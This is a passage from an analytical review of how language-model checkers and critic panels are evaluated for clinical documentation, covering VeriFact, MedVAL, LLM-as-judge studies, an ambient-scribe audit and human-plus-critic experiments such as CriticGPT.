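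In a simple model with two labels and independent clinicians, a new clinician would match a three-person majority on 84.7% to 90.0% of the sentences and 88.5% to 92.9% of the claims. The lower figures apply if all the disagreement comes from statements that split clinicians evenly, and the higher ones if clinicians are equally likely to make an error on every statement. VeriFact would still match the majority more often than a new clinician on sentences, but on single claims it would be between level with the clinician and four points behind.

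A more serious problem is that nearly all the statements in the model-written summaries were supported. The preprint also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement adjusted for chance. With two labels it is

AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = 2π(1 − π).

Here p_a is the observed agreement and π is the share of statements labelled "supported", averaged over the clinicians' reference labels and VeriFact's. After Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels, agreement on sentences was 92.8% and AC1 was 0.92, which gives a π of about 0.95. Allowing for rounding, the clinicians probably labelled between 92% and 97% of the sentences "supported". A checker that always answered "supported" would therefore find no errors but still agree with the clinicians about as often as VeriFact did.

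The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well VeriFact finds unsupported claims. On single claims, agreement with merged labels was 89.3% and AC1 was 0.88. Even with the rounding most favourable to VeriFact, the average of its rejections and the clinicians' would have been about 80 per 1,000 claims. They would have disagreed on 107, so both would have rejected only about 27 of the same claims. If each rejected 80, VeriFact's detection rate and precision for unsupported claims were both about one third. On sentences, the rounded figures allow a wider range, and the two rates could be as high as 60%.

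VeriFact did better than this on the physicians' own summaries, where unsupported claims were common because physicians also draw on information outside the notes. A checker that always answered "supported" would have agreed with the clinicians on no more than about 75% of these claims, while VeriFact reached 79.2% with merged labels, so it can evidently detect missing support. But claims based on a physician's bedside knowledge differ from a writer model's occasional mistakes, and the model-written summaries are a better test of whether VeriFact can detect those mistakes.

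### Clinicians disagree about which statements are wrong

Pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time on statements that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". This is partly a result of selecting statements that way. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%. Any rarely used label will therefore look contested if the calculation covers only statements for which somebody used it.

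The three clinicians seldom agreed unanimously that a statement was "not supported". At least one of them chose this label for 3,402 statements, but the published figures imply that all three chose it for only about 4% to 8% of these. Some of the disagreement was over which negative label to use, "not supported" or "not addressed". Sentences with several claims were also difficult to label, because one part could be right and another wrong.

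For most of the suspected errors, a different group of three clinicians might have produced a different reference label. The high overall agreement, both among clinicians and between clinicians and VeriFact, comes mainly from statements that everyone accepted. The study is good evidence that VeriFact accepts supported statements about as reliably as a clinician does, but much weaker evidence that it finds errors as well as a clinician, because the clinicians often disagreed about which statements were errors.

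Unstable labels can make a good checker look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are really unsupported. The clinicians' labels identify 40 of them and also reject 19 of the 950 supported claims. Measured against those labels, three imaginary checkers would score as follows:

| | Agreement with the labels | Measured detection rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 97.1% | 68% | 100% |
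| Checker that copies the clinicians' labels | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Checker that always answers "supported" | 94.1% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect checker and the useless one differ by only three percentage points in agreement with the clinicians, and the checker that repeats the clinicians' mistakes agrees with them most. In a real study, correlated errors between clinicians and a checker would also make the checker look better than it is.

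Agreement with unstable labels can still show whether a checker would label statements much as a typical clinician does, but not which of them is right when they differ. To determine that, someone has to check the disagreements against the source, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the checker.

### Training a checker without clinicians' labels

Since clinicians' labels are expensive, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained checkers without any. Their method, MedVAL, relies on deliberately degraded text:

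1. GPT-4o receives a source, such as the findings in a radiology report, and writes a summary with errors of a chosen severity. A clean summary of the same source serves as a comparison.
2. GPT-4o grades both summaries against the source.
3. The method discards examples in which the grades are far from the intended severity, and trains another model on the rest.

The severity scale has four grades, which Aali and colleagues defined with physicians:

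| Grade | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | Expert must rewrite the text |

For the calculations, the grades correspond to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If δ is the intended severity, c the grade of the clean summary and d the grade of the degraded one, the score for each example is

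M = 1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6.

MedVAL keeps examples that score at least 0.9. Suppose GPT-4o gives the clean summary a 0. If the degraded summary should have been a 0.67 and GPT-4o gives it a 0.33, the score is 0.96 and MedVAL keeps the example. If it should have been a 1 and GPT-4o gives it a 0.33, the score is 0.85 and MedVAL drops the example. The filter therefore keeps examples where GPT-4o's grade is one level away from the intended grade, but not two.

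The trained model learns GPT-4o's grades, including any wrong ones that pass the filter. On the four-grade task, the small model Qwen3-4B's F1 rose from 42.8% to 52.7% with GPT-4o as its teacher, but only to 43.3% when the model generated and graded its own examples.

Twelve physicians graded 840 test outputs. These included answers to questions about medication, summaries and simplified versions of radiology reports, Spanish translations of hospital summaries, and notes from consultations. Aali and colleagues counted grades 3 and 4 as unsafe. Across five models, the average F1 for identifying unsafe outputs rose from 66.2% to 82.8%:

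| | F1 before and after | Detection rate before and after | False-alarm rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.3% → 80.9% | 8.6% → 91.9% | 4.0% → 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% → 80.4% | 67.0% → 78.8% | 34.9% → 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0% → 82.3% | 85.8% → 83.9% | 35.7% → 24.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 84.8% | 19.3% → 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.8% → 84.9% | 83.5% → 79.2% | 13.9% → 9.4% |

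Almost four-fifths of the gain in average F1 came from Llama 3.2 3B, which had labeled nearly every output safe before training. The average for the other models rose from 78.9% to 83.3%. The published rates imply that about 56% of the outputs were unsafe, so a checker that labeled every output unsafe would have an F1 of about 72%, higher than the average for all the models before training.

Training mainly led GPT-4o to raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer unsafe outputs. That tradeoff could be worthwhile where errors are rare. If 5% of outputs were unsafe, the proportion of flags that were correct would rise from 24% to 31%, but the model would miss about one unsafe output in five instead of one in six.

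The test also differs from ordinary use because the writer models were told to introduce errors, at the same four levels as in training. They did not always comply, so the outputs mixed requested and natural errors. The physicians did not know about the instructions and graded only what they read. Their grades are therefore real clinical judgements, but the text they graded had an artificial share of serious errors. MedVAL's results thus fall between those of a planted-error experiment and those of a test on ordinary drafts.

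Aali and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was statistically non-inferior to a single human expert on 90 outputs that several physicians had graded. They used the majority grade as the reference and drew one physician's grade at random for each output to represent the single expert. GPT-4o counted as non-inferior if they could be confident that its F1 was no more than five points below the single expert's.

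This was a demanding test in one respect, because the physician's own grade had helped to form the majority. But it covered only 15 outputs from each task, and it tested only GPT-4o, not the small model that Aali and colleagues released for others to use. Agreement among the physicians also varied by task. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.94 for the translations but only 0.56 for one-line summaries of patients' questions. All the models scored relatively poorly on those summaries, and it is hard to know how much of that was due to the models themselves.

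### Ratings of whole summaries

Some judges rate a whole summary instead of flagging individual statements. Croxford and colleagues based one on the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire covering nine qualities of a clinical summary, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, scores from OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The median difference was zero, and the model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury of several models can reproduce experts' fact-checking.

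Other studies are less encouraging. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, had six models rate 180 summaries of Russian patient records. Groups of three radiologists had already agreed on a rating for each summary. Consistency, measured with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, reached at most 0.76 for relevance, and no judge scored above 0.66 overall.

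Those coefficients make the agreement look stronger than it is. Each appears to compare two sets of ratings, in which case a value of 0.5 means no relationship, 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.52, and 0.66 corresponds to only 0.32. The judges could also be inconsistent. A Mistral model gave one summary 6 out of 7 for completeness but 4 out of 10 when the scale changed, although it listed the same shortcomings both times.

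Pakull and colleagues looked more closely at the direction of such errors. They had six open-weight models rate summaries of medical reports and nursing records on scales adapted from the PDSQI-9, the same tasks that clinicians at a German university hospital had completed. They then closely analyzed the ratings from gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that matched the clinicians best, with example ratings in its prompt. Its scores still differed from the clinicians' consensus in 57.2% of cases.

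Many of these differences were small, but they were systematic. On the five-point scale, the model rated report summaries 0.66 points higher than the clinicians did for accuracy and 1.31 points higher for conciseness, but 0.48 points lower for thoroughness.

Pooled statistics can hide this leniency. Across all judges and prompts, chance-adjusted agreement on report summaries ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, which researchers conventionally call substantial to almost perfect. But the measure gives considerable credit for near misses, so a judge can score well while consistently rating accuracy too high.

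Giving the models the rules used to train the human raters made every model's scores less accurate, whereas example ratings helped most of them. The written rubric in the severity test by Fox and colleagues made models agree more with each other, but that does not guarantee that they agree more with clinicians.

Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges' scores diverged most from the clinicians' where the clinicians were unanimous. This is partly a result of the measure, which compares a judge's scores with the full spread of the clinicians' scores, so any deviation counts heavily when every clinician chose the same number. The average size of the judges' errors, by contrast, fell slightly as the clinicians' agreement rose.

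### Finding serious errors in letters to patients

One part of the German audit is closer to a checker's work in a clinic. Llama 3.3 70B had written letters to patients explaining the recommendations of a tumour board, a meeting of cancer specialists. Two oncologists independently marked errors in 710 sections of these letters. In the reference labels, a section counted as wrong if either oncologist found a major or critical error, even if the other missed it.

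Detection rates ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt. MedGemma, a model with additional medical training, had the lowest rate. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), but its AC1 of only 0.517 implies that it also flagged about a third of the sections without a serious error. With the same prompt, a reasoning version of the Qwen model raised fewer false alarms but caught 62% of the errors.

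The audit also tested whether judges could choose between a physician's and a model's discharge summaries for the same patient. Clinicians preferred the physician's summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but gpt-oss-120b did so in only 66.3%. When the order of the summaries changed, every judge was more likely to switch to the model's summary than to the physician's. The Qwen model that wrote the summaries was not the most biased judge, so a preference for its own writing does not explain the pattern. A hospital could not safely use these judges to decide whether a model writes better summaries than its physicians.

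The researchers used six open-weight models from 2025 as judges, choosing them because European hospitals can run them on their own computers. The leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Reviewing every flag

The cardiology study's audit of every flag also compared four ways of retrieving guideline passages. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags pointed to real errors, depending on the retrieval method. Limiting the search to the relevant guideline and section gave the best results.

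GPT-5.4, the writer model, then rewrote the flagged claims, for up to three rounds. After Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated flags on the same claim, they had 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct false alarms. The rewriting fully corrected 38 of the errors and reduced eight more to narrower, more defensible claims. But the writer model also had instructions to fix the 75 correct claims that were wrongly flagged, and it made 15 of them wrong.

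The checker was still flagging real errors in 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%). There were 49 such errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them. Masimov and colleagues describe this as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude from the 284 real errors the checker had first flagged.

However, the 1.7% does not include errors that the checker had accepted. Extrapolating from the internist's review, Masimov and colleagues estimated that about 452 (95% confidence interval 95 to 963) of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or almost one for every four answers. On this estimate, the checker caught 284 of 736 errors on its first pass, or 39% (23% to 75% across the confidence interval). The share of final answers with an error is therefore probably much higher than 1.7%.

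The errors the internist found among the accepted claims were small departures from the guidelines. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another said the guideline firmly recommends a treatment that it only says doctors "should consider". Such errors are easy to overlook, but some could change a patient's treatment.

In this study, the internist confirmed 59 of the 62 distinct claims that the researchers had provisionally classed as real errors, but the researchers classified the false alarms themselves. Because only one clinician took part, there is no way to tell from this study how often another would have agreed. Readers can at least check the decisions, because the checker cited a guideline passage for each flag and the researchers released their data.

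## Audits of commercial scribes and the effect of the checking standard

Clinicians often disagree about which statements in a note are wrong, so the error rate auditors find in a commercial scribe depends partly on the standard they apply. Fox and colleagues measured this effect by auditing three ambient scribes with critic models in August 2026, then repeating part of the review with the same model and notes but a more lenient instruction.

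### How the audit counted errors

The audit used 142 consultations, none with real patients. PriMock57 supplied 57, ACI-Bench supplied 45, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The paper calls the scribes A, B and C. Scribe A received transcripts and generated two notes per consultation, using different templates. Scribes B and C received replayed audio and each generated one note per consultation. The researchers had only Scribe C's note for one consultation, so the total was 565 notes.

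Critic models then searched the notes in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript in twelve separate passes. Eleven passes each looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or an omission, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. Only the 5,898 that it rated high or medium went forward.
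3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which come from different model families, separately reviewed each remaining candidate. Their instruction was to refute it "if at all defensible", and also whenever they were uncertain.
4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases in which the two reviewers disagreed.

Both reviewers upheld 423 candidates, and GPT-5.4 upheld another 195. The total of 618 includes duplicates, because several passes could find the same error. A model then grouped findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, grouping by similar wording, gave between 352 and 529.

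Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one upheld error, and duplicates don't affect this share. Some of the errors could have serious consequences. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A colleague relying on that note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. In another consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In a third, held by telephone, the doctor said an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

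The 31.3% applies to this mixture of consultations and is not a rate for scribes in general. The share was 43.4% for PriMock57 consultations but 13.5% for the ten that one researcher wrote without knowing which kinds of error the others were trying to provoke. It also ranged from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A worked from a transcript while the other two worked from audio.

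None of the scribes had a patient record, which probably added some errors. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Other notes turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an upheld error to 24.8%, because 37 of the 177 such notes had no other upheld error. Scribe C's share drops to 30.3%, slightly below Scribe B's 31.9%, so the products' ranking also depends on what information the auditors gave them.

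The 24.8% is not an estimate for a scribe connected to a hospital's records either. Access to those records might prevent other kinds of error too, such as wrong drug names, but it could also lead a scribe to copy old mistakes into new notes.

### The same candidates under a lenient instruction

For the controlled comparison, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, with all 1,295 of their candidates that had passed the importance filter. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these candidates again with the same evidence and settings. The researchers had also stored each reviewer's original verdicts, so they could compare four ways of reviewing the same material:

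| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both reviewers, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction led Claude Opus 5 to uphold about eight and a half times as many candidate errors. It upheld 902 that it had previously refuted and refuted none that it had previously upheld. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose less, by a factor of about three and a half, because a note counts only once however many errors it contains.

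Under the strict instruction, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and anything clinically immaterial don't count as errors. Under the lenient one, an error is anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note enters the record, even if the problem is minor or arguable. Part of the difference in results therefore comes from a broader definition of an error, and part from giving the candidate the benefit of the doubt. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

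It also does not show which rate is closer to the truth. The sample contained no deliberately false accusations, so nobody knows how many of those Claude Opus 5 would have accepted under the lenient instruction. The strict instruction required it to refute even real errors whenever it could find a defence for them. One vendor could honestly report that 28% of these notes contain an error and another that 97% do, without the two disagreeing about any sentence in the notes.

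### What the second model family changed

Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in almost twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. But adding GPT-5.5 and the deciding vote to Claude Opus 5 raised the share of upheld candidates by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 3.7 points).

The small change in the total conceals a larger change in which candidates counted as errors. In the sample, the full panel upheld 38 candidates that Claude Opus 5 had refuted and dropped 25 that it had upheld. The published counts make it possible to work out the same exchange for the whole audit:

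| First-round verdicts | Candidates | Upheld in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both upheld | 423 | 423 |
| Only GPT-5.5 upheld | 680 | 172 |
| Only Claude Opus 5 upheld | 132 | 23 |
| Both refuted | 4,663 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 alone would have rejected more than a quarter (172) of the 618 final errors. The final total was still close to the number Claude Opus 5 alone would have upheld, because GPT-5.4 refuted three-quarters of the candidates on which the first two models disagreed. If both reviewers had to uphold an error, 7.2% of all candidates would have been upheld, compared with 20.9% if one vote were enough. A service that adds a second critic therefore has to decide how to handle disagreements, and in this audit that choice could have nearly tripled the number of flags.

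The two model families gave the same verdict on 86.2% of candidates, and 92% of those shared verdicts were refutations. Because both families refuted most candidates, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44, usually considered moderate.

Even strong agreement would not show that the shared verdicts were right, because both models could make the same mistake. The audit provides even less evidence about errors that none of the twelve passes proposed. Claude Opus 5 carried out the whole search, and GPT-5.5 saw only the candidates that the search found and the importance filter kept. The filter also discarded 7,780 candidates that nobody has reviewed since.

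The one-point difference is therefore not evidence that a second model family adds little when it reads the notes itself. Testing that would require running GPT-5.5 for its own twelve passes and counting the genuine errors that only one of the two models found.

### Why wrong doses survive review more often than omissions

The strict panel upheld some types of error far more often than others:

| Type of error | Candidates | Share upheld |
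|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle a dispute about a dose by checking the transcript, for example when the doctor said 1,000 mg and the note lists 500 mg. To uphold a reported omission, the reviewer must also decide that the note should have included the fact. A reviewer told to refute whatever they can will often find an argument against this, such as that the detail is too minor for a short note or that another section already implies it.

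The difficulty was different in the companion benchmark, where Fox and colleagues found that ordinary critics detected omissions at close to chance. Those critics had to notice that something was missing. In the audit, a dedicated search had already identified the missing fact, so the reviewers only had to judge whether leaving it out was an error.

To see why the panel refuted so many omissions, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 40 of the refuted ones. It rated 17 of the missing facts as immaterial and nine as unnecessary in that kind of note. Ten appeared elsewhere in the note, and one had never been in the transcript. It rated only three as real omissions that the panel had wrongly refuted. GPT-5.5 had been one of the original reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work.

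The ten facts that appeared elsewhere in the notes could be counted as either recorded or omitted, like the planted omissions that left a copy in another section. The panel counted such facts as recorded. An auditor who required each fact to be in its proper place would report more omissions from the same notes.

The panel upheld 15.3% of the omissions it rated highly important, close to the 15.7% for other candidates with that rating. But it gave that rating to only 26.5% of omissions, compared with 34.1% of all candidates, so its importance ratings could have been biased against omissions.

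Under the lenient instruction, the relative differences between types shrank. The share of upheld candidates had ranged from 2.8% to 30.8% across types in the sample, and it now ranged from 63.0% to 94.3%. The share rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is easy to defend as harmless, but most reviewers would still want it moved.

A type of error with a low survival rate can still be harmful. The errors upheld even under the strict instruction include an electrocardiogram that the note recorded as performed, although the practice had yet to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics that the note recorded as two prescriptions. Two groups of such errors contain 46 findings, and a model applying a written severity scale graded 44 of them critical.

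The checking standard also affects which errors scribes appear to make. Omissions made up 23.1% of the upheld errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits of model-written notes by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and their colleagues, all of which used human reviewers. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabricated content, the omission search alone would have produced about 316 findings instead of 78, so the low share is poor evidence that these three scribes leave out less than others. Products do differ, however. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's, as judged by the same reviewers.

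### What the clinicians' checks can establish

Two clinicians reviewed samples of the panel's decisions without knowing which candidates it had upheld. Fox, the lead author, judged 20 of 21 upheld errors to be genuine. Hannah Warren-Miell, a doctor with no other role in the study, confirmed all 12 upheld errors in a separate sample. On their own, these results suggest that few of the 618 findings are false, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the share of genuine errors extend down to 77% and 76%.

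The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had refuted, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine too. In total, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 candidates. They may have been right each time, in which case the panel is accurate when it upholds an error but refutes many real ones. Or they may have been inclined to accept any specific claim of error that came with quotations from the note and the transcript. The samples contained no deliberately false candidates, so the results fit either explanation.

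There is some support for the first. The 13 refuted candidates came from a group of 1,697 that the panel had rated highly important, so many of them could well be real errors that the strict instruction excluded. If all 1,697 were real errors, the number of findings would rise from 618 to 2,315, or 39% of the reviewed candidates. Thirteen cases are too few to support that estimate, especially since two concerned the same exchange about medication.

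In another session, Fox, the physician, rejected eight of ten refuted omissions and declined to judge the other two. But Fox was asked whether the study should have counted each omission, and most items showed only the relevant part of the note, so the session doesn't rule out that Fox readily accepts flags when the evidence is laid out in full.

More clinicians would not necessarily settle the matter. Fox and colleagues cite *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (Bergman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed only weakly (Gwet's AC1 = 0.24).

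A better check would mix in false flags, such as a claim that a note omits an allergy it clearly records. The share of false flags that clinicians accepted would show how far to trust their approval of the others. This would still measure only whether flags are correct. To estimate how many errors the search missed, clinicians would have to read whole notes and transcripts without seeing any flags.

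### Two vendors' own comparisons

Teams at two scribe vendors also found that the checking standard changes the result. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a critic model check notes from 100 anonymised consultations. The first version of the critic flagged every claim the transcript did not explicitly state, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second version accepted medical synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences, and the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% human annotators found.

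Many of the first critic's flags were unhelpful. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had called it by its brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because nobody had said "emesis". It also flagged a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the doctor had never named it. The second critic accepted that diagnosis as a reasonable inference because the patient took ibuprofen daily, had burning stomach pain after meals and was about to be tested for ulcer-causing bacteria.

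The changed definition may not account for the whole drop. The second critic could also look up drug names and medical terms in a database, and it checked each claim against facts from every section of the note. Vachhani and colleagues did not test these changes separately. The audit by Fox and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point because they changed only the instruction and its closing question.

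Similar averages also don't prove that the second critic and the human annotators flagged the same claims. One of the paper's examples suggests that the new standard can be too generous. The second critic accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The same note gives the man's age as 54 and records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. The transcript doesn't include his age, although anonymisation may have removed it. It records that he smoked for about fifteen years but not how much, so a clinician could not infer the pack-year figure from it.

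Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, a clinical documentation company. A standard that accepts more inferences makes such companies' products look more accurate, which is a reason to have their choice of acceptable inferences tested independently. Their objection to literal checking may still be right, because a clinician who received a flag for every synonym would soon stop reading the flags.

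The other comparison comes from *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a second 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues. It covered 385 pairs of notes from five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the scribe's notes, while unassisted clinicians found them in 6.2%. All the preprint's authors had ties to the vendor whose product they were evaluating.

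These figures come from different reviewers, not from one reviewer given two sets of instructions. If every note the automated reviewer flagged had an error, the clinicians, with their rate of 6.2%, must have missed some of them. They found only about a quarter if they raised no false alarms. If the clinicians found every faulty note, at most a quarter of the automated flags were right. The true rate could also lie between the two figures, or above both, because both reviewers may have missed the same errors.

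Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest. Their employer, Composo, offers independent evaluation, so it benefits from a finding that vendors' error rates are hard to interpret. They did not evaluate a Composo product or use one to produce the results. They published the prompts, verdicts and transcript evidence but withheld the scribes' notes and identities, partly because the products' terms of service restrict republication. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but cannot recheck the rate for any particular scribe.

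### What to ask about a quoted error rate

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain its rate of errors and omissions from the supplier, but there is no accepted way to measure that rate. *Validating Digital Scribes* (2026), a review of published evaluations, found that none of the included studies had used an established validation framework. A buyer therefore needs the supplier's method as well as the rate, starting with the exact instruction given to reviewers and several examples of what they did and did not count as an error.

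Error rates also depend on the unit and the severity threshold. A small rate per sentence can become a large rate per note. Fox and colleagues point to *DeepScore* (Oleson, 2024), in which a vendor reported that its product captured 90.2% of relevant information. The vendor counted only major or critical gaps as defects, which a reader could not tell from the percentage.

Buyers should also ask which errors the auditors looked for. Fox and colleagues, for example, did not search for stigmatising language, so their results don't show whether the notes contained any. The vendor should explain whether a fact in the wrong section counts as an omission. If the scribe will have access to patient records when used in the clinic, testing it without them may misstate its error rate.

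A falling error rate may reflect a change of reviewer rather than a better scribe. In a pilot for the audit, an older panel of models upheld 37.3% of candidate errors, while the panel in the final version upheld 10.5%, but the notes and the search had also changed. To show improvement, a vendor would need to run the same reviewer on old and new notes. Fox and colleagues ran their panel only once, so the normal variation between identical runs is unknown.

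A hospital choosing between scribes would get the most useful figures by applying one method to its own consultations, including notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe. The audit had no such notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether the scribes made more errors than doctors working without them. The model calls cost about $530 for 565 notes, or just under a dollar each, but the hospital would need permission to send full transcripts to outside companies.

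A small trial would detect only large differences between scribes. The rate in the sample of 115 notes was 27.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. That interval is too wide to distinguish two scribes whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

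## Trials of human reviewers working with a critic

In the scribe audit, models decided which reported errors to uphold. In a clinic, the person who signs the note decides, often within minutes, so a checker's value depends on what that person does with its flags.

### How an unreliable critic can still help

Scalable oversight relies on errors being easier to check than to find. A reviewer may have to read a whole draft and its source material to find an error, but may need only one passage to judge whether a reported error is real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software, where verifying a reported bug is easier than finding it. A reviewer who could not supervise a model alone might therefore be able to do so with a critic's help, even if the critic is often wrong.

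In the apixaban example, a doctor working alone would have to notice that the dose in the discharge summary differs from an order in one ward note. If a critic highlights "5 mg" and quotes the order for 2.5 mg, the doctor can confirm the error in seconds. If the critic wrongly objects to the restart date, the doctor can confirm the date in the same note and dismiss the flag. This takes a little time but does not harm the summary.

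This works only under four conditions:

- The critic catches errors that the reviewer would otherwise miss.
- The reviewer can judge a flag faster and more reliably than they could find the error.
- False flags are rare enough, or easy enough to dismiss, that the reviewer keeps reading them.
- The reviewer keeps checking the text that the critic has not flagged.

How easily a doctor can judge a flag depends on the type of error. Two short quotations are enough to show a contradiction. If the critic flags a missing fact, the doctor can look for it in the note, but must also decide whether it belongs there. An invented detail, such as the 400 mg ibuprofen dose in the knee consultation note, is harder to confirm because no single passage shows that nobody mentioned a dose. The doctor has to remember the visit, search the transcript or trust the critic.

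That search can take more time than a doctor has when the hospital record is long. The hypothetical checker in the first section would raise about 1.8 flags on a typical 29-sentence note. Checking those flags would take more than four minutes at the pace of the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact. In a recent trial in Kenyan clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes.

### The first experiments, on summaries and code

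Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. They then asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in summaries from the model, from people writing honestly and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit them.

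The hidden flaws provided an answer key, because the person who wrote each misleading summary could check whether a reviewer had found the flaw. The same person judged whether the reviewer's other criticisms were valid:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

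The critiques helped reviewers find more flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less accurate. But because reviewers wrote more criticisms, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

Reviewers reported a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries without its critiques and in 78% with them. These summaries had no answer key, so the increase could include mistaken criticisms. Most of the critiques concerned missing content. The increase was largest for minor errors, although reviewers also found more serious ones.

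The reviewers had no time limit, and those given critiques took slightly longer because they wrote more. A doctor between appointments may not have that extra time.

Saunders and colleagues found signs that a model can detect a poor answer without being able to describe the flaw, which leaves the reviewer with no specific claim to check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. The researchers used this code to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, and compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. These contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

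Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. For a test of teamwork, the researchers gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. On code with bugs that models had introduced naturally and people had already found, the results were:

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
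|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors mainly removed bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. The team did not cover more problems than CriticGPT alone, as it should have if the contractors had searched as carefully as they did without it and the two had missed somewhat different bugs. Perhaps CriticGPT had already found everything the contractors would have found, or perhaps they searched less because the form already contained comments. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

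McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but invented more too. They could adjust this balance by changing the length of the critiques, but they did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap does not measure how much critiques help, because the answers CriticGPT flagged probably contained more errors to begin with.

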